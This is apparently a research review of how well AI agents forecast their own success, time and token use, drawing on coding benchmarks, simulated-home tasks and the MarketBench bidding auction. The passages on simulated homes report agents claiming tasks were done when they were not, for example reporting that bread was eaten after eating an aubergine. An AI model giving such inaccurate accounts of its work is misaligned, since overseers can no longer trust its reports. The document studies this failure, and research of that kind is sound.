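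Success also depends on the scaffold, which the forecasting prompt described only as "a terminal environment". With a different scaffold, Qwen's success rate on TBLite fell from 43% to 25%, and with another, GLM-5.2 reached 84%. If their forecasts stayed the same, the gap between forecast and success rate would grow to about 55 points for Qwen and almost disappear for GLM-5.2. Some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge may therefore be missing information about the tools. A fairer test would describe the scaffold before asking for the forecast, or let the agent try it out first.

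## Forecasts before, during and after the work

An agent that has finished a task can't make any more slips, so if agents were overconfident only because they left out future slips, their overconfidence would disappear by the end of the work. Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates of success before, during and after the same attempts. The estimates came from a separate agent, the estimator, which ran on the same model but took no part in the work.

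### The same model as worker and estimator

Their measure is P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". For a task $t$, a model $M$ and the information $I$ available to the estimator,

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{an agent built on } M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid I).$$

Only the estimator's information changes between stages. Before the work, it has the task description and can search the project's code but not run or edit it. During the work, it sees the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it sees the finished patch (the agent's changes to the code) but not the steps that produced it.

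Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark meant to be harder and more realistic than SWE-bench Verified. On average, the tasks require changes to 107 lines of code in about four files. The table shows the mean estimate and the AUROC at each stage. The means in the first row and the bug-finding row are the success rate plus the rounded overconfidence gap.

| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex: mean | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: mean | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: mean | AUROC |
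|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| After 25% of steps | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| After 50% of steps | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| After 75% of steps | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
| Finished patch | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Finished patch, asked to find bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
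| Actual success rate | 35% | | 22% | | 27% | |

With 100 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance cannot explain the large gaps before and after the work.

The estimator had time to study the code and think of a plan, so the forecasts it made before the work could be estimates of the chance of success if execution were faultless. GPT's average forecast would fit this explanation if 70% of its plans were correct and mistakes in execution ruined half of those. Claude's would fit if mistakes ruined 58% of its correct plans. Gemini's would fit only if nearly all its plans were correct and mistakes ruined 78% of them, which is hard to believe. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that Gemini is reluctant to express uncertainty. They did not measure how often the plans were correct, so GPT and Claude may also have overrated their plans.

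### Falling confidence during the work

Estimates fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. With a quarter of the steps left, Claude's average estimate was 17%, ten percentage points below its actual success rate. An estimator that assumed flawless execution from then on would forecast too low only if it underrated the plan or the work already done.

The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Between the first and last checkpoints, Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 points in runs that failed, so a larger drop was, if anything, a good sign. If the estimates had fallen because the estimator ignored the chance of slips at first and then saw the agent make them, they should have fallen further in the failed runs. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

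The estimators may have been reacting to unfinished code, or to the false starts that successful runs also contain. Claude's average estimate rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% for the finished patch, perhaps partly because it no longer saw the false starts. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet models judged their own work and became more confident as they went along.

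### Overconfidence after the last step

In the database example, an estimator that ignored only future slips would start 41 points too high, but the gap would close if it detected every slip in the finished result. In the coding study, GPT's gap was 35 points before the work and 38 after it, and Claude's was 37 and 34. Gemini's shrank from 77 to 55 points but remained the largest. Future slips can't explain overconfidence about a finished patch, so the estimators must have failed to detect many wrong patches. The cause of the earlier overconfidence is still unclear. An estimator might ignore future slips at first and then overlook the actual ones, or it might overrate plans at both stages and approve a patch that correctly carries out a wrong plan.

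In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, an estimator gave the agent a 45% chance of success. It wrote that the biggest risk was not knowing, without an outside reference, the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser uses to display web pages. A second estimator, which saw the finished patch, gave it 82% and wrote that "logic seems sound". The patch failed. If the agent used the wrong name for the setting, it lacked knowledge that more careful execution would not have supplied. The second estimator had no outside reference either, but it accepted a plausible patch instead of treating the name as uncertain.

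Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch shifts the estimator's attention from how hard the task is to how plausible the code looks. AUROC was higher before the work than after it for all three models, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. For GPT they are 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after, and for Claude they are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The study therefore can't show that seeing the patch makes estimates worse, though it gives no sign that seeing it helps.

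### Asking for bugs

In another version of the test, the prompt told the estimator to look for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. The estimator took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7, and the cost per patch rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

The bug-finding estimator found an error in a patch for OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The patch was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results, and it added the identifier to the list of data fetched from the database. But a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results. The bug-finding estimator found this and gave the patch a 25% chance of success, while the ordinary estimator gave it 85%. The patch failed. The error was visible in the finished code, whether the agent had never planned to change the later function or had planned to but didn't.

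The bug-finding prompt reduced the overconfidence gap by 12 to 15 points for every model. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would also reduce the gap, but it wouldn't make the estimator better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the estimates fell for correct patches and for wrong ones.

| Model | Drop for correct patches | Drop for wrong patches | p-value of the difference |
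|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt just lowered the numbers. Platt scaling, a simple way of rescaling forecasts, calibrated them much better. It replaces a stated probability $c$ with

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell+b)}}, \qquad \ell=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

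where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to known results. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates gave an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. When $a$ is positive, the order of the estimates does not change, so AUROC stays at 0.58. Always stating 35% would also be almost perfectly calibrated on these tasks.

The prompt may have helped Gemini and Claude distinguish good patches from bad ones, but neither difference is statistically significant. Even Claude's bug-finding estimates, the best of the three sets, had a Brier score of 0.26, which is worse than the 0.20 Claude would have scored by always stating its success rate of 27%.

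### Favouritism and faulty tests

Estimators might also be overconfident because models rate their own work more highly than other models' work. Kaddour and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini, but not Claude, each judge both models' patches. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Some of that difference may be justified, since GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

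The benchmark's tests may be a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by investigator agents and software engineers, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working patches. In one case, the instructions specified one space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two.

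Most of the overconfidence remains even after a generous allowance for tests that reject correct patches. Suppose the tests for 30% of the tasks reject every correct patch, and the agents solve those tasks as often as the others. The true success rates would then be 50% for GPT (0.35/0.70), 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude, and their estimates for finished patches would still be too high by 23, 46 and 22 points respectively. The mislabelled patches also explain little of the weak discrimination. Correct patches would make up 23% of GPT's recorded failures, and removing them would raise its AUROC only from 0.58 to about 0.60.

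The tests can also pass wrong patches, which makes the estimators look less overconfident than they are. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an audit of 100 random tasks, found many whose tests barely checked the required function. In another task, a correct patch would fail because the tests required the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of".

### What reviewers can recognize

Kaddour and colleagues' estimators could not run any code, which may be why they missed so many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang let the reviewers write and run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong.

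At the low effort setting, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches, Sonnet 65% and Haiku 78%. At the high setting, they accepted 45%, 49% and 51%. The reviewers made far fewer errors on correct patches, rejecting them in only 27 of 315 reviews across all models and settings. So they approved too many patches even when they could run code, although they accepted fewer wrong ones at the high setting.

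These rates are probably higher than they would be for wrong patches in general, because the sample excluded any that the ordinary tests had caught. A reviewer could also reasonably accept 32 of the 55 wrong patches, since the task description may not require what the stricter test checks. Without those 32, the evidence is no longer enough to show that high effort catches more errors than low effort.

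Another experiment suggests that models may misjudge patches more because they have to work out what counts as correct than because they can't follow the code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was shown a correct patch and the tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it predicted other patches' test results with 93.0% accuracy without running them. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the same model had an AUROC of only 0.55 as an estimator. The figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks and patches differed and accuracy depends on the share of patches that pass.

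Agents that do research on the web judge their finished work better. Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of about 0.89 for final confidence on BrowseComp, whose questions combine several clues about something hard to find. On expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it was about 0.79. The difference may arise because an agent can check a candidate BrowseComp answer against each clue. These agents could also draw on everything they had found while doing the work, unlike an estimator that sees only a patch.

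### Agents in simulated homes

*EmbodiedMonitor* put similar questions to eight models, each controlling an agent in simulated rooms. All eight attempted the same 100 tasks, which ranged from waving to sequences such as washing the agent's face and then eating bread. Before each task, the model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave its confidence that the list would prove exactly right. It updated both during the task, and at the end it reported which requirements it had met.

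In about half of the runs, the simulator disrupted the agent's actions, for example by making it drop an object or stop walking too early. The agent usually had to detect this from the next image and description of the scene. These mishaps were not the agent's own errors, but a forecast that assumed every action would work as intended would leave them out too.

Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. Their forecasts moved down towards the actual results as they worked, but at the end most still overestimated what they had achieved. Averaged over the eight models, the expected calibration error was 36 points before the task and 22 points afterwards. Some of this error is probably chance, because about 10 points remained at each stage even after the researchers rescaled the confidence. Excluding those 10 points, the error fell by more than half between the forecasts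 made before the task and the reports made after it.

In the coding study, by contrast, GPT's and Claude's overconfidence hardly changed between the start and the end. The results from the simulated tasks are more consistent with the idea that forecasts leave out future mishaps, whether the agent or the simulator causes them. However, forecasts could also improve during a task because the model discovers that its plan was bad or that it can't find an object.

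The models also failed to recognize errors that had already happened. In the face-washing task, one agent picked up an aubergine instead of the bread and ate it. It reported progress on both actions, with 99% and 96% confidence. In another task, an agent dropped its bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, which was visible on the floor. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27 points.

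*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separated doing a task from recognizing that it was done. Its agents also worked in simulated homes, but saw only images and received no message about whether an action had worked. Each had to end with a report on the result. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its attempts with a false report, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% with one. For the ten models examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress. A small slip near the end of a good plan can't explain those reports. The models may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a way to stop, but the experiment doesn't show which.

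Even in tasks that required only looking at an object and reporting its state, such as whether a lamp was on, GPT-5.4 reported correctly in 72.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6%. To test whether help with execution would improve the reports, Chen and colleagues told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate then rose by 13.9 percentage points, and the share of tasks it both completed and reported correctly rose by 13.0 points. GPT-5.4 gained only 4.5 and 2.3 points on these measures, and more than half of its attempts still ended in a false report.

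An older experiment shows the same problem in agents that did receive messages about their actions. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a simulated robot that had to swap a mug and a cube. A heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of its attempts but reported success in all of them. Some agents would not start a task because they judged that they had already completed it.

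### Telling the two faults apart

Researchers could plant known slips, such as a mistyped setting, in correct patches to test whether an estimator ignores future slips or can't recognize wrong results. If the estimator reliably caught them but still overestimated the chance of success before the work, failure to recognize slips would not explain its forecasts, and it would be plausible that it ignored future slips or overrated the plans. If it missed them, its confidence in finished patches would be unreliable, whatever had caused the earlier forecasts.

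Repeated attempts at the same task would also help, because an estimate made after the work can distinguish between them, while a forecast made beforehand can't. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how well a monitor separates successful from failed runs of the same model on the same task. Kaddour and colleagues had only one attempt per model and task, so their AUROCs don't separate the ability to recognize hard tasks from the ability to recognize failed attempts. If the agent made the same plan each time, its attempts would differ mainly in execution, and an estimator that gave them all the same score would be failing to detect errors in execution.

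## Agents that bid for software tasks

In the coding studies described so far, every model's forecasts before it started work were higher than its success rate. On MarketBench, a benchmark from April 2026, several models' forecasts were lower than their success rates. Fradkin's *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)* presents the benchmark as a test of whether AI agents know enough about themselves to take part in a market for work. In such a market, each agent would bid low for the tasks that suit it, so the client would not need to know which agent is good at what.

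The benchmark uses 93 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the same kind as those in SWE-bench Verified. Before starting a task, each of six models estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt.

| Model | Mean forecast | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (92 tasks) | 76.6% | 81.5% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% | +12 points |
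| GPT-5.2-pro, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (average) | about 68% | about 77% | about −9 points |
| All six | 72.7% | 79.0% | −6 points |

The averages for the group of three are calculated from the other rows. With 93 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain the gap for Opus but not the gaps for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. All three GPT models were underconfident. The two Claude models' forecasts were closest to their actual success rates, though Fradkin warns against drawing strong conclusions from this.

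Only the Claude models had better Brier scores than always stating the base rate would have earned. For GPT-5.2, always stating the base rate of 80.6% would have scored 0.156, and always stating 63.2% would have scored 0.186. Its forecasts were too low, so they would have had to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones fairly well just to match the base-rate score.

Removing slips almost never hurts, so an agent that judged its plans correctly and ignored slips would not forecast below its success rate. GPT-5.2's chance of success without slips must have been at least 80.6%. If slips ruined a tenth of its attempts with a right plan, that chance was about 90%, or 26 points above its forecast. GPT-5.2 could therefore have ignored slips only if it also greatly underrated its plans. Gemini's average forecast would exactly match its chance of success without slips if slips ruined 13% of its attempts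 with a right plan. Ignoring slips can explain both results only if the two models also rate their plans very differently.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were also in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which used harder tasks. On MarketBench, Opus's success rate was 54 points higher than in that study, but its average forecast was only 13 points higher. Gemini's forecast was higher on the harder tasks. The comparison is rough because Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters could read the project's code first, but neither model's forecasts came close to tracking its success rate.

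### A harder task than the real one?

The forecasting prompt showed only the task. The models then worked in a scaffold that let them run commands, test their changes and revise them. A model that took "one attempt" to mean a single patch written without feedback would have forecast its success under harder conditions than it actually faced.

A second experiment with the same models indicates how much harder the tasks are in a weaker scaffold. This scaffold accepted one complete patch per attempt and offered no command line or test results, but it allowed a second attempt after a failure. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 24 (48%) in the weaker scaffold and 37 (74%) in the stronger one. If the weaker scaffold lowered its success rate by the same 26 points on all 93 tasks, GPT-5.2 would solve about 55%, and its average forecast of 63.2% would be 8 points too high. With only one attempt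 per task, the forecast would be even further above its success rate. GPT-5.2 could therefore be underconfident or overconfident, depending on which scaffold it was forecasting for.

Testing also lets an agent replace a bad plan. Suppose an agent's first plan is right 60% of the time, and testing leads it from half of its wrong plans to a right one. If it executes flawlessly, it succeeds 80% of the time, so a forecast that assumed flawless execution of only the first plan would be underconfident by 20 points. MarketBench is therefore evidence against forecasts of flawless execution only if the models' forecasts covered the whole attempt, including revisions. Researchers could check this by asking for two forecasts per task, one for a single untested patch and one for work in the stronger scaffold, and then running the agent both ways.

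Memorization could also raise a model's success rate above its forecast. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the fixes may be in the models' training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests whether a model can recall the fix for a SWE-bench Verified task from the task's identifier and parts of its description, without seeing any code. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that excluding contaminated tasks from Verified lowers the success rates of the ten leading submissions by up to 11.8%. A relative reduction of 11.8% would lower GPT-5.2's success rate from 80.6% to 71%, still 8 points above its forecast. Memorization alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, unless SWE-bench Lite is much more contaminated than Verified.

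The hard-easy effect is another possible explanation. Michael and colleagues found that all but one of their 11 models were consistently underconfident on science and reading-comprehension questions, where they did very well. These questions leave little room for slips in execution. But models with high success rates aren't always underconfident. Over all their question sets, Michael and colleagues' models were 88% confident on average and 79% accurate. The MarketBench models also succeeded 79% of the time on average, but forecast only 73%. GLM-5.2 was overconfident in *Blind Spots* at a success rate of 73%, although it too saw little more than the task description.

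A model can be underconfident even after using the tools. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after they had finished. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of 15 models that was consistently underconfident. On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, all the models were overconfident. Missing information about the scaffold can't explain Opus 4.7's underconfidence, since it had just worked in that scaffold.

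### From a forecast to a bid

In MarketBench's simulated auction, a formula turned each model's forecasts into a bid. The client pays only for a successful fix. If a model expects to spend $\hat c$ on a task and to succeed with probability $\hat p$, it breaks even on average at a payment of

$$b = \frac{\hat c}{\hat p}.$$

The client draws a maximum price at random, and the model wins the task if its bid is lower.

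Suppose an attempt costs 30 cents, the model's cost estimate is accurate, and a winner that succeeds receives the maximum price. At GPT-5.2's average forecast, its bid is $0.30/0.632$, or 47 cents. At its actual success rate, the bid would be 37 cents. If the maximum price is 42 cents, GPT-5.2 bids too high to win a task that would have earned it an average profit of about 4 cents. At Gemini's average forecast, it bids 32 cents, although it also needs 37 to break even. If the maximum price is 35 cents, Gemini wins the task and loses about 2 cents on average.

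Gemini won 84.6% of the auctions. Fradkin attributes this to its overconfidence, but overconfidence lowers its bids by only 13% in the bidding formula. Its cost estimates probably mattered more. The models also underestimated their token use, typically about fivefold, and an error of that size lowers a bid by 80%.

GPT-5.2 made a profit of about $0.006 per task, while an oracle that knew in advance which tasks GPT-5.2 would solve would have made $0.385. Better forecasts could close only part of this gap, because the oracle also knows how chance will affect each attempt and never pays for a failure. In the example with 30-cent attempts, failures cost GPT-5.2 about 6 cents per task on average. Even an agent that knew its exact probability of success on every task would pay for some of those failures.

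### Showing each model its record

In a follow-up, each model received a short card about its record before making its forecast. The card gave the model's success rate on the other 92 tasks, its average forecast and its usual error in estimating tokens. If at least five of those tasks came from the same software project as the task being forecast, the card usually gave separate figures for that project. For one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed a success rate of 81.5% and an average forecast of 76.6%. The figures for 21 other SymPy tasks were 85.7% and 68.0%. The instructions were to start from the record and adjust for each task.

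| All six models | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Success rate | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.1065 | 0.0616 |
| Brier skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |

Brier skill is $1 - B/B_0$, where $B$ is the forecaster's Brier score and $B_0$ is the score from always forecasting the base rate. A negative value means the forecasts are worse than always forecasting the base rate.

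The card nearly removed the average error, but the models could have scored just as well by copying the success rate it gave them. That rate leaves out the current task, so it is slightly higher for tasks the model fails than for tasks it completes. Copying it makes every error $93/92$ times as large as the base-rate forecaster's, which gives a skill of $1-(93/92)^2$, or −0.022. The models' average forecast was 1.6 points too high, so they did not just copy the rate, but their adjustments for individual tasks did not, on balance, improve the score.

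Profits in the simulated auction fell slightly, and the distance to the oracle hardly changed. The card mainly affected who won, with Gemini winning less often and the OpenAI models more often.

The second experiment, with the weaker scaffold, also tested a working market, in which the six models bid for the 50 tasks and then carried them out. Each model stated a price $a$ and a probability of success $p$, and the task went to the one with the highest score,

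$$p\,(U-a)-(1-p)F-C,$$

where $U$ is the value of a fix to the client, $F$ is a penalty for failure and $C$ is the expected cost of running the model. After a failure, a different model got the second attempt. The market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same scaffold. A repeat of the market run solved only 23. With records added to the bidding instructions it solved 28, and when a single model assigned the tasks instead, the total was 27. Two runs with the same settings differed by six tasks, so these results don't show that the records helped.

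Even if the improvement is real, it might not have come from more accurate self-assessment. In this version, each model was instructed to start from its past success rate minus its past overconfidence gap. Gemini would start at 68%, although it had solved 81% of the benchmark's tasks. The rule corrects overconfident models twice, because a past success rate already reflects actual performance, so it could help the market just by making Gemini win less often.

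### Knowing the average and knowing the task

Suppose a client values a fix at $10 and can hire a strong agent for $3 per attempt or a cheap one for $1. Both agents can solve 45% of the tasks, only the strong one can solve another 30%, only the cheap one can solve 5%, and neither can solve the remaining 20%. Always hiring the strong agent nets the client $0.75 \times 10 - 3$, or $4.50 per task. Always hiring the cheap one nets $4.00, as does hiring both every time. If the agents correctly predicted which tasks they could solve, the client could give each task to the cheapest capable agent, skip the tasks that neither can solve, and net $6.60 per task.

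If the agents base their forecasts only on their average success rates, the strong one states 75% for every task and the cheap one 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the client always picks the strong agent and gets $4.50, the same as without any bids. MarketBench's card mainly gave the models this kind of average information. To gain the other $2.10, the forecasts must also distinguish the tasks an agent is likely to complete from those it is likely to fail.

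Discrimination is also of limited use in a market if every agent knows only which tasks are hard for AI models in general, because the client then learns which tasks to skip but not which agent to choose. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that models' knowledge is mostly of this general kind.

Records sorted by type of task can supply some of what is missing. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes an auction that corrects each model's stated confidence using past results on similar tasks. Unlike a single correction for all tasks, this can change which model looks best for a given task. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the system answered 71.9% correctly, compared with 68.1% for the stronger of its two models alone. Some of the gain may come from a planning stage that splits questions into steps. On scientific programming, the system solved 44.4% of subproblems, compared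 with 44.2% for the stronger model alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest the correction worked less well there because they had fitted it to competition programming.

An agent may learn some things about a task only by working on it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 before it worked on mathematics problems and 0.79 afterwards. Agents might therefore bid better if they could start a task first, but the losing bidders would then have spent money on work they aren't paid for. Finishing a task also doesn't guarantee that an agent can tell whether it succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' confidence after the work matched their overall success rates better than older models' did, but on GAIA it was no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

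## Forecasts of running time and token use

Agents that leave rework out of their forecasts would underestimate the time and tokens they need, but only slightly if they rarely make mistakes. In the 20-step example, repairs add only about 7.5% to the number of steps. Real forecasts are off by much more. Recent agents mostly overestimate their running time, while agents in several studies underestimate their token use.

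### The planning fallacy

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in the 1970s. In the best-known experiment, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. They also predicted how long they would need if everything went as well as possible (27 days) and as badly as possible (49 days). Their ordinary forecast was close to their best-case forecast, and the average thesis took longer than their worst-case forecast.

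Buehler and his colleagues attribute the bias to people forecasting from their plan for the current task and neglecting how similar tasks went before. When participants thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans and seldom about past experience. The bias disappeared when the researchers had participants connect past experience to the current task. Forecasting from a plan is close to assuming flawless execution, but students' plans also leave out delays, such as illness and other courses, that an agent working without interruption doesn't face.

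### Forecasts in minutes

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for the same bias in AI agents and mostly found the opposite. Their 222 tasks came from 18 benchmarks and included exam questions, software projects, office work and replications of research papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra worked in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and Fable 5.1 worked in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent saw the task and forecast how many minutes it would need. It did the task, with no time limit, in a separate session so that the forecast could not influence the work.

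| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median running time | Average ratio of forecast to running time | Typical error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6-fold |

The last two columns are geometric means. A forecast twice as long as the run and one that is half as long cancel out in the average ratio, but each counts as a twofold error in the last column. Fable's forecasts were only slightly too long on average, but individual forecasts were often far too long or far too short. Sol's error was mostly a consistent overestimate.

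To see whether forecasts grew with the length of the task, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted

$$\log \hat T = \alpha + \beta \log T,$$

where $\hat T$ is the forecast and $T$ the running time. If $\beta$ is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to running time, and if it is 0, they don't grow at all. The result was 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra. When a run took ten times as long, Sol's and Fable's forecasts were about 8 times as long, and Astra's about 13 times. The agents clearly distinguished short tasks from long ones.

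That may be easy when some tasks are exam questions and others are research projects. In an earlier experiment, all the tasks came from ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program by studying how the compiled version behaves. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 usually forecast about 90 minutes, whatever the program, and $\beta$ was only 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its forecasts looked accurate. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long. In a later experiment with the same kind of task, letting Sol read the documentation and try out the program made its forecasts longer but no more accurate.

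Forecasts also depend on who the question says will do the task. In 4,100 short sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's forecasts for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by only about 10%. For rebuilding LuaJIT, which runs programs written in Lua, Fable forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, for a person. When explaining forecasts about themselves, the models listed the technical steps. People who underestimate how long a task will take (the planning fallacy) reason in much the same way, but the models' forecasts for themselves were mostly too long.

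### Forecasts in tokens

A model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends it the whole conversation each time, and the provider counts that text again as input tokens. Text that the model writes counts once as output tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models forecast their input and output tokens for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Before forecasting, each agent could explore the code and run existing tests but could not start the repair. It then gave separate estimates for phases such as reading, debugging and checking.

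All eight models underestimated input and output tokens. The error was largest for input, where forecasts changed little even when actual use ran into the millions. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have biased forecasts towards that number. But when Bai and colleagues removed the example, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated even more.

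In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked models to forecast a single token total after seeing only the task. They report a median ratio of forecast to actual tokens of 0.02, which would mean that models typically used fifty times as many tokens as they forecast, but their other figures suggest a smaller error. A summary of the same six models and 93 tasks gives a median of 0.19. The averages for individual models imply ratios from 0.03 (Gemini 3 Pro, which on average forecast 1,801 tokens and used 55,969) to 0.67 (GPT-5.2-pro, which forecast 2,647 and used 3,970). Fradkin and Krishnan don't explain the discrepancy, but 0.19, about a fivefold underestimate, fits the individual models much better.

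GPT-5.2 forecast that it would use 2,909 tokens but used 25,036. It also underestimated its chance of success. An agent that assumed flawless execution would underestimate its token use but overestimate its chance of success, so that assumption alone can't explain both errors.

Each model saw a card showing its record. Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it had estimated. Multiplying new estimates by a factor like this would have removed most of the average error, but the median ratio of estimated to actual use across all six models rose only from 0.19 to 0.25. The models' success forecasts moved much further towards their record.

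*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted Bai and colleagues' method as a baseline for its own forecasting program. The agent inspected its workspace and then gave a median forecast and a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts were off by 152,000 tokens on average, in runs that typically used about 250,000 to 310,000. A forecast that always used the median token use of other tasks would have been off by 179,000, so inspecting the code reduced the error by only 15%. In repeated runs of the same tasks, the 90% ranges contained 52.7% of outcomes. These figures ignore the direction of the error, so they show that the agents were too sure of their forecasts but not that the forecasts were too low.

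### Why the errors might point in opposite directions

The forecasts in minutes and in tokens come from different models and tasks, which may partly explain the split. But a forecast in minutes can also be too long even if it leaves out rework. If an agent expects half as many steps as it will take, and thinks each step lasts six times as long as it does, its forecast will be three times the actual running time, like Sol's average. AgentTime therefore shows only that some other error outweighs whatever agents leave out, not that they allow for rework.

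One possible explanation is that models learned how long tasks take from text about human work. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) argues that models have learned how long tasks take people but have no experience of their own speed. On 68 short tasks that models finished in 1 to 90 seconds, GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Most of these tasks took a single response, so leaving rework out of the forecast would have made little difference. GPT-5 also picked the wrong task as the slower one in 9 of 11 pairs where the task that looked harder finished sooner.

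Fable and Sol expected people to take three to four times as long as they would themselves, so models don't simply repeat human times, but they may not shorten them enough. On short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than a person, while on long tasks both expected to be about ten times as fast. Their forecasts in that study were also more accurate for longer tasks. In Garikaparthi's tests, however, two small open models forecast too little time, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with it.

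Those results fit better with models being unable to estimate their own speed, which could make forecasts wrong in either direction. The same model may also run at different speeds on different hardware, and the prompt contains no information about its speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this indirectly by asking agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. With the whole record available, Sol's typical error was 1.07-fold. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues to the time, it was 5.4-fold, and Fable's and Astra's were about 2.6-fold. The agents could still see all the rework they had done, so leaving out rework can't explain these errors. Much of the increase came from exam questions, and errors on the other tasks were between 1.4-fold and 2.0-fold.

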